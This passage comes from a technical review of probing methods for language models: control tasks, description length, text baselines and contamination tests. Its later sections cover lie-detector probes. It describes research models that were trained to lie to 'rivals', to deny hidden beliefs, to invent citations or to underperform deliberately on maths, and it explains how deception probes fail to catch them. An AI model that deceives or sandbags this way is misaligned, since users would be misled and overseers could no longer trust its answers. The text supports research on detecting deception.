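3. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags:

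$$\text{selectivity}=\text{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and matching it to a memorised tag. On words absent from the training data, it can do no better than chance.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
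| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly tied on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most common way to restrain such probes, did not raise its selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with 1,000 hidden units scored slightly higher on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

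Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes are slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this. If so, the first layer's small lead is weak evidence about how well it represents grammar.

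Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains tags by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on a control task. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when the probes being compared use the same activations.

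A probe can have high selectivity because it follows a property that correlates with the target, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. The control rules out memorisation of words, but random labels are unrelated both to the target and to everything that correlates with it. If every true statement in a dataset is also a familiar one, a probe that follows familiarity will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high.

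Researchers can also design control tasks for other confounds they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with average AUROC margins of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B that position cannot explain.

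### Description length

A probe's selectivity depends on its size and training settings, so researchers have to search for good values for both. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that includes the effort of learning the task. It is the number of bits needed to send a set of labels to someone who already has the activations.

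If both have a probe that gives probability $p(y_i\mid h_i)$ to the correct label $y_i$, Alice can send $n$ labels in

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid h_i)$$

bits. Confident correct predictions cost almost nothing. But Bob does not have the trained probe, and leaving out the cost of conveying it would make a huge probe that had memorised every label look free.

The *online code* accounts for this cost indirectly. Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$. With $K$ possible labels, the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The total is

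$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid h_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

For example, suppose 100 yes/no labels are encoded in blocks that end at 10, 50 and 100. The first ten labels take 10 bits. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on those ten, the other 90 take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 24 bits. If a probe for a second property is still at chance after ten examples and reaches 0.9 only after fifty, the total is about 58 bits. Comparing only the fully trained probes would show no difference between the two properties.

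Voita and Titov's other version, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)+\operatorname{mean}_{\beta}\,C(\theta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and the KL term measures how far training had to move the weights. The second term is the average of $C(\theta)$ over weights drawn from $\beta$, where $C(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the labels when Alice and Bob share a probe with weights $\theta$.

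Voita and Titov applied both codes to the ELMo tagging task. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. The two codes gave similar results. The table shows the online code lengths, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
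| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the random tags never had the shorter code. The variational method also removes units that a probe does not need. For the model's first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units on the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 on the random ones.

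A short code is evidence that a probe can quickly find some regularity. Like selectivity, it does not show which regularity the probe found, and an obvious confound also gives a short code.

### Whether activations can contain more than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$,

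$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),$$

which is how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. A network computes $R$ from a sentence $S$ by a fixed rule, and no fixed rule can add information about $T$. Therefore

$$I(T;R)\le I(T;S).$$

If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a researcher can know this before training any probe.

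Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if the information is there. They also reject the preference for simple probes. If $H_q(T\mid R)$ is a probe's average prediction cost in bits, then

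$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R),$$

so the best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate, however large it is. And they see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language partly consists of having memorised its words.

Their experiments measured how much multilingual BERT, another language model, adds to static word vectors, and found that the word alone already provided most of the information the probes recovered. For part-of-speech tags, BERT's activations gave more information than the word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always below 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag. For labels of grammatical relations, which depend more on context, BERT helped in every language, but by at most 12%.

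In the other six languages, the estimated gain for tags was zero or negative, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, because the activations also contain the word's identity. Pimentel and colleagues explain that, with limited training data, the information was harder for the probes to extract from BERT than from the simpler vectors. Their estimates therefore depend on both how much information there is and how easy it is to extract.

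If the objection is right, researchers can still use probing to measure how easily a model with limited capacity can extract a property from the activations, and whether that is easier than extracting it from the text. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but most people can read only the original. Ease of extraction matters inside a network because later layers can also perform only limited computation. If a linear probe can recover a property, a later layer could recover it with a simple operation, although only an intervention can show whether it does. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that the field develop a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Description length is one candidate, since it counts the data or the model size that a probe needs.

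"A linear probe with 1,000 examples recovers grammatical role from this layer but not from the word vectors" is a finding that can turn out to be false, whereas "this layer contains information about grammatical role" is too vague to be much of a finding.

### What a text-only classifier can do

The simplest text baseline is a classifier trained on word counts, using the same labels and the same training and test split as the probe. Noël used this baseline and found that word counts almost perfectly separate the items in a popular evaluation-awareness test.

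*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares word-based classifiers with linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Each dataset pairs similar sentences that differ in the property of interest.

| Property | Word-based accuracy | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 | Training step at which probes reach 0.70 |
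|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words ("betrayed" / "greeted") | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.98 | 2,000 |
| Moral content that depends on context | 0.63 | 0.77 | 5,000 |
| Correct syntax | 0.59 | 0.77 | 6,000 |

Probes succeeded earlier on properties that were easier to read from single words. This difference alone might explain the order, as Reblitz-Richardson recognises, so the last column is not enough to conclude that the model learns morality before syntax.

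The dataset for context-dependent moral content has 200 pairs in four constructions. One construction varies the motive, as in lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Another varies the person affected, such as a hungry or a wealthy stranger. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words. At the end of the model's training, the probe averaged 0.85 on unseen constructions, about the same as on new pairs from familiar ones. The fair baseline for that 0.85 is the 0.60 that a word-based classifier scored on unseen constructions; the classifier scored 0.63 on familiar ones.

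This result rules out a probe that has memorised which words go with which label, but it is weaker evidence that the model combines words into a moral judgement. A word-based classifier treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, so it will almost certainly fail when the words change. A classifier that used static word vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together, might generalise to unpleasant words it was not trained on, and would be a harder baseline to beat.

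How researchers split the data determines which shortcuts a probe can use. A word-disjoint split keeps the test set's marker words, the words that reveal the label, out of training, and a template-disjoint split does the same for sentence frames. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, used a template-disjoint split to probe six models for gender, race, religion and age. The same eight pairs of marker words per attribute, such as "man" and "woman", therefore appeared in both training and test data. When every sentence contained a marker, all 24 probes reached an AUROC of 1.000, a score they could have achieved by recognising those words alone.

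### Subtracting surface differences

Sometimes no split can remove the surface differences. This can happen in tests for benchmark contamination, which check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A researcher can train a probe to separate suspect items from items the model cannot have seen, but the two sets usually differ in other ways too. For example, WikiMIA, a common test set, contrasts older Wikipedia text with newer text. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found that a classifier without access to the activations under test reaches about 0.855 accuracy on it. A probe's success on WikiMIA is therefore not, by itself, evidence of memorisation.

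Braun's text-only baseline combines several nuisance controls:

- averaged word vectors
- short character sequences
- simple counts such as length and punctuation
- the probabilities that an independent model assigns to the text.

The obvious next step is to subtract the baseline's accuracy from the probe's at each layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_\ell=\text{Acc}_\ell-\text{Acc}_{\text{text}}.$$

Braun tried this on simulated data without contamination, using a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The largest $\Delta_\ell$ raised a false alarm in 3% of runs with 96 control features and in 99% with 1,200. A classifier with many features and few examples learns poorly, so enlarging the control set lowered the baseline's accuracy and made the probe look better.

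Instead, Braun looks at how accuracy changes with depth. The statistic uses weights $w_\ell$ that sum to zero, so any constant baseline cancels:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\text{Acc}_\ell-\text{Acc}_{\text{text}})=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{Acc}_\ell.$$

Surface differences can also become easier or harder for a probe to detect at deeper layers. To correct for this, Braun splits the unseen items into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the original sets do, measures the depth profile for these groups, and subtracts it from the original profile. The method found no contamination in four well-matched comparisons with Pythia models. It is inconclusive on WikiMIA because the text alone separates the two sets too easily. Even a positive result would only show that the probe beat the surface features the researcher included.

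### When a failed probe is informative

A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because its score can depend on the corpus as well as the model. Hai and Li describe an auditor who checks one model for gender information with the same kind of probe on different sets of sentences. The AUROC is 1.0 when every sentence mentions gender, 0.70 on a corpus where about seven in ten sentences do not, and 0.55 on 100 sentences with even fewer mentions.

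To explain the drop, they assume that a share $\alpha$ of the texts carries a marker and that the rest are neutral, with labels unrelated to their content. Let $s$ be the distance between the two marked groups, relative to the spread within each group. The best AUROC that any linear probe can reach is then

$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

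where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text carries a marker. At $\alpha=0.3$, neither does in 49% of pairs, and the probe can only guess. Even if $s$ is very large, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.755. Hai and Li's 24 probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73 in this condition. Under the same assumptions, the limit applies to nonlinear probes as well, so a more powerful probe would not help.

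The size of the test set determines whether an audit can distinguish such a signal from chance. For a score unrelated to the labels, the AUROC on $n$ held-out texts, half from each class, has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. With 100 texts that is 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above chance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the audit needs an AUROC of about 0.60 to report a signal. If one text in twenty carried a clear marker, the expected AUROC would be only 0.55, and the audit would miss the signal about four times in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 870 texts.

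For weakly separated groups, Hai and Li give the approximation

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})}{s\,\alpha}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate, $\gamma$ is the chance of missing a real signal, and $z_q$ is the point below which a share $q$ of the normal distribution lies. This assumes the best possible probe. In their simulations, trained probes needed two to two and a half times as many marked texts in the mix. Cross-validation also widened the spread of chance results by roughly 20 to 30%, so they use a stricter threshold. They recommend that an auditor whose sample is too small report the test as "underpowered", not the model as "unbiased".

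A failed probe is informative when the sample is large enough to reveal a signal of the size that matters. Even then, it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property, as the researcher defined it, at that layer with that much data. For example, linear probes failed to classify Othello stones as black or white, but succeeded once Nanda and colleagues relabelled each stone as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

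The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models arrange the months in a circle. Odd and even months alternate around such a circle, so no straight line separates them, even though each month's position identifies it exactly. Researchers can test for this by trying a nonlinear probe. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe reached only 0.560 on one layer of a transformer. A probe with a hidden layer reached 0.525, so the low score was probably not caused by using a linear probe.

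Braun also ran the contamination test on models known to have been trained on the test items. Other researchers had added randomly chosen questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to the models' training data, 7 times for one model and 50 times for another. Because the selection was random, text-only classifiers could barely separate the added questions from the rest (about 0.51). One of four comparisons initially looked significant ($p=0.0075$), but it involved the model with fewer repetitions, and $p$ rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the estimated baseline. Braun found no reliable sign of contamination, even in the model trained on the questions 50 times.

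## Truth and lie probes whose labels fit more than one target

Control tasks can show whether a probe might have memorised its labels, but not which property the labels stand for. If two properties coincide on all the training data, they produce the same labels, and a researcher could name the probe after either. Using a smaller probe or adding more data of the same kind does not help, because the labels still fit both properties.

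This problem is serious for lie detection, where a common plan is to fit a truth probe where a model answers honestly, then apply it where the model might lie. Several groups have found that probes can score below chance on deceptive answers. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that ambiguous training labels can produce the same score while the truth remains easy to decode, so a low score is not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

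### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) contains a secret bit, such as an "access flag" set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting the letter.

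| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". A probe fitted on these trials therefore has the same weights whether its labels are the true bit or the prescribed answer. The two interpretations make opposite predictions only on rival trials.

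Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one whose true bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

$$A_{\text{truth}}=P(s_1>s_0)+\tfrac12P(s_1=s_0).$$

For the prescribed answer, the positive cases are the rival trials whose true bit is 0, so

$$A_{\text{answer}}=P(s_0>s_1)+\tfrac12P(s_0=s_1).$$

Either $s_1$ is larger, or $s_0$ is larger, or they tie, so these probabilities add up to 1 and

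$$A_{\text{truth}}+A_{\text{answer}}=1.$$

This holds for every model and every layer. A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and the ally trials give no reason to call it a truth probe rather than a prescribed-answer probe.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model, by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The trained model gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 across three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same held-out activations, so the model had not erased the true bit.

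The mixed probe is not the ally-only probe with its sign reversed. A reversed probe would also rank the rival trials correctly, but it would rank the ally trials backwards. On four reward-trained models, the two probes' directions had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer, whereas reversing the sign would give −1. The mixed probe also cannot be deriving the true bit from only the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. That would require flipping the answer for rivals, which a linear probe cannot do, just as it could not recover the colours of Othello stones from whose turn it was.

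When truth and the prescribed answer match on every training example, which one a probe follows depends on the model and the layer. One version of Llama-3.1-8B learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and its ally-only probe scored 0.815 for truth. Even in models where the final-layer probe got truth backwards, ally-only probes at some earlier layers scored 1.000.

Refitting a probe for each new condition can also mislead. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. A single probe, fitted on one version and then frozen, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials from the other 14. When Jayabahu instead refitted the ally-only probe for each of those 14 versions, its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth.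 In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Tests on ally trials could not have revealed this difference, because both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. Jayabahu froze mixed-fit probes from this game and applied them to a version in which the model had to work out the bit for itself. The frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000.

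The experiment's main limitation is that the prompt in the original game states the bit, so a probe might only be reading a copy of the prompt that persists in the activations. The harder version addresses this by instead giving the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. On one Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived rivals reliably in the harder version.

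Besides having unambiguous labels, the mixed probes trained on 700 examples, about twice as many as the ally-only probes, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The results show that the bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The game also has only one-token answers. Separating the labels requires labelled examples of deception, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Jayabahu claims only that a low score does not prove that the truth has disappeared, not that perfect aliasing caused the low scores in earlier studies.

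### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

In ordinary chat data, a true answer is usually also the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, the one its current character would endorse, and the one that obeys its instructions. A probe trained on such data might track truth or any of these other properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that separate them.

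Von Klinski and colleagues first tested the probes on role-play. Their dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models to 1,486 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, once truthfully as a helpful assistant and once falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. A probe could score perfectly on these responses just by detecting the assistant's system prompt, so the researchers also ran the probes with both answers placed under the character's prompt.

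Three further tests set truth against one competing property at a time:

- Likelihood: the prompt rewards wrong answers and shows many earlier rounds in which the model gave them, so the wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

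A probe that follows truth should score 1 on these tests, and one that follows the competing property should score 0.

Von Klinski and colleagues evaluated eight earlier probes, which differ mainly in their training data. One comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). After the model gives an answer, the user asks whether it lied and applies the probe to the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". The table gives the AUROCs of five earlier probes and the new probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

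| What the probe was trained to separate | Original prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
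| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance test was the hardest for the earlier probes. An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe almost always gave the better score to the wrong answer in the right brackets. Only one earlier probe, which is not in the table, scored above chance on this test, but it scored 0.000 on persona belief.

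A mismatch between answers and prompt does not alone explain why the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.328 under the shared character prompt. The model would not have written half of the answers under that prompt, which could have caused the drops in score. To check this, Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the assistant's prompt, where half are also out of place, and the probe scored 0.991.

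The new probe is a linear classifier trained on true and false facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Its training data also include "forced-opposite" questions, for which the system prompt instructs the model always to give the wrong answer. For example, the instruction might be "always answer with No", followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. Von Klinski and colleagues supply both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label them by factual correctness. The obedient answer is false, yet the model assigns it more than 99% of the probability, so a probe that tracked obedience or likelihood instead of truth would misclassify these answers.

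These questions account for most of the improvement. The first row of the table shows a probe trained on much the same facts without the questions. Adding them for the same two topics raised its score on compliance from 0.105 to 1.000 and its score under the shared character prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. The perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, since the probe was trained to ignore compliance. The result on the characters is better evidence, but the two tests overlap because a true answer under a character's prompt is also disobedient and unlikely. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe scored 0.900 under the shared prompt, slightly below an older probe's 0.934, and only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard.

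On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. On the role-play responses, its AUROC was 1.000 under their original prompts but 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounds probably remain. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist may treat the true answer as the lie when asked whether it lied. The test with Nora might miss this because it mentions her belief without requiring the model to speak for her.

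### When the labels contradict the model

Other work suggests that answer probability can determine what a correctness probe learns. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained some probes only on questions where the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the alternatives, and others only on questions where it did so for a wrong answer. They always labeled the correct answer as positive.

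Yu and colleagues tested all the probes on the same new questions and compared them with a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the probes whose labels agreed with the model's preferences beat this baseline, and the probes whose labels conflicted with those preferences fell below it.

They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model preferred. On a science-exam dataset, these probes then picked the correct answer for Qwen2.5-7B 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. A probe that has learned only what the model prefers can therefore be good at finding correct answers, because the model tends to prefer them.

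Yu and colleagues argue that these probes measure the model's distribution over answers, not the concepts they are named for. But when nothing in the prompt rewards a falsehood, the model's preferred answer is also a reasonable guess at what it believes. The correct labels on the conflicting questions may therefore not match the model's beliefs, in which case a probe for belief would fail in the same way as a probe for probability. Von Klinski and colleagues' likelihood test separates belief from probability better, because its prompt makes a false answer likely on an easy question, such as whether 11 is prime.

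### Honest text that sets off a deception probe

Some disagreements about probes come from different definitions of a lie. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two published deception probes on text that resembles deception but is not meant to deceive anyone. One probe was built from instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other from role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie.

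The role-play probe and the instruction probe both wrongly flagged between 87% and 100% of the examples in four conditions, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor rehearsing a line such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Their false-alarm rates were below 36% when the model played an alien, paraphrased a deceptive line, or translated one into Spanish. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the responses and the instruction probe only 4%.

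Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes do not detect an intention to deceive. The probes may instead respond to role-play, false content or deception as a topic. The results cover two probes on one model. If the target were false statements, some of the alarms would be correct, such as an alarm on a wrong answer in a game that calls for wrong answers. The actor's line is harder to classify because nobody in the scene sincerely asserts it.

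Von Klinski and colleagues would classify the peasant differently. Under their definition, a model lies when it contradicts its *default belief*, which is what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They check this by sampling five answers to each question, and they keep only the questions the assistant answers correctly. A model playing a medieval physician who denies modern medicine is therefore lying, whereas Gupta and colleagues count the peasant as honest for making similar claims. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons, because a false answer can harm a user whether or not the model is playing a part.

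Other definitions draw the line elsewhere:

- *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right.
- Cooney and colleagues require a false statement that the model believes to be false in the context where it makes it. Knowing the truth in some other conversation is not enough.
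- Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. Such a statement can turn out to be true, and the model need not intend to mislead anyone.

None of these definitions covers all deception. A car dealer who says "it passed its last inspection", knowing that the brakes have failed since, misleads the buyer without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive in this way, and argues that truth probes are the wrong tool for catching it. A lie probe that doesn't flag such statements is working as designed, but a user would be wrong to conclude that there was no deception.

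### Looking for beliefs without labels

Human labels record what people think is true, which may differ from what a model thinks. Burns and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this with *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which uses no truth labels. It turns each question $q$ into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe $p$ gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimises

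$$\bigl[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\bigr]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2,$$

added up over all the questions, where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the "yes" and "no" versions. The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would behave like this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions fits the formula perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. Set $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$. The first term becomes

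$$\bigl[h(q)-(1-(1-h(q)))\bigr]^2=0,$$

and the second is also zero, because either $h(q)$ or $1-h(q)$ is 0. Whether a question has an even number of letters would do as well as whether its answer is "yes".

The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express most of these properties, so they ran experiments on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, CCS and two other unsupervised methods dropped to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many CCS runs instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" with perfect accuracy.

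In a more realistic version, the prompt included a statement that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, so the model may have predicted that the text would continue with her opinion. This would fit Farquhar and colleagues' wider concern that a search for consistent beliefs can find those of a character the model is simulating.

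CCS makes the aliasing problem worse because its formula fits every yes/no property, not only two like the labels in Jayabahu's game. CCS tends to find the property that stands out most in the activations.

### Whether there is a belief to detect

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS and a 2023 probe by Azaria and Mitchell, which learns from labelled statements, failed to generalise. They also argue that, even if language models have beliefs, such methods are unlikely, for conceptual reasons, to find them. Better training data might fix a probe that follows the wrong property, but it cannot help if the model has no single state that counts as a belief.

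The journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* rejects several arguments that models cannot have beliefs and treats the question as an empirical one. In the later *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four standards for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, use, and uniformity, which means that the same representation works across different subjects. They expect many structures in a model to be roughly coherent, so coherence alone does not identify belief. Farquhar and colleagues' proof supports the same conclusion. Uniformity would let a researcher fit a probe where the answers are known and trust it where they are not. Jayabahu's ally-only probe, by contrast, is accurate on allies but fails when the speaker changes.

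Uniformity is also the easiest of the four to dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that, on many accounts, a belief does not require an internal representation. If a belief is a pattern in what someone says and does, a model could have one even if no single direction in its activations represents it. A failed probe would then be weak evidence that the model has no beliefs.

### Models with verified beliefs

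Researchers often test lie detectors on models that they have trained to deny something, such as having a hidden goal. But such a model might have come to believe its denial, or might produce the words as a reflex. In either case it is not lying, and a lie detector should not flag it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of these models and found limited evidence that they believed what they were trained to deny.

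Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. One type treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly at maths in English. The models mention the hidden fact in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

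A model could learn to write such reasoning without believing it, so they also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, they asked the model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the intended gender in 78% of such cases, compared with 49% for a similar model from earlier work. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

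Cooney and colleagues point out that this method is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is a kind of lie detection, so they can only build test cases whose lies are detectable in some way. A model whose written reasoning didn't reveal its belief would not be included in the test set.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. On models that were only prompted to lie, three detectors that did not read the reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, the "Did you lie?" probe fell to 0.65, a probe based on honest and dishonest instructions to 0.52, and a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions to 0.50. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

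Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could still help an auditor decide where to look, but it could not support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal, with 95% probability". They consider current detectors far from good enough to support such claims.

### A broader dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues use training data that avoids most questions about what a model believes. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict either a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output, so their labels do not depend on which model is reading the text.

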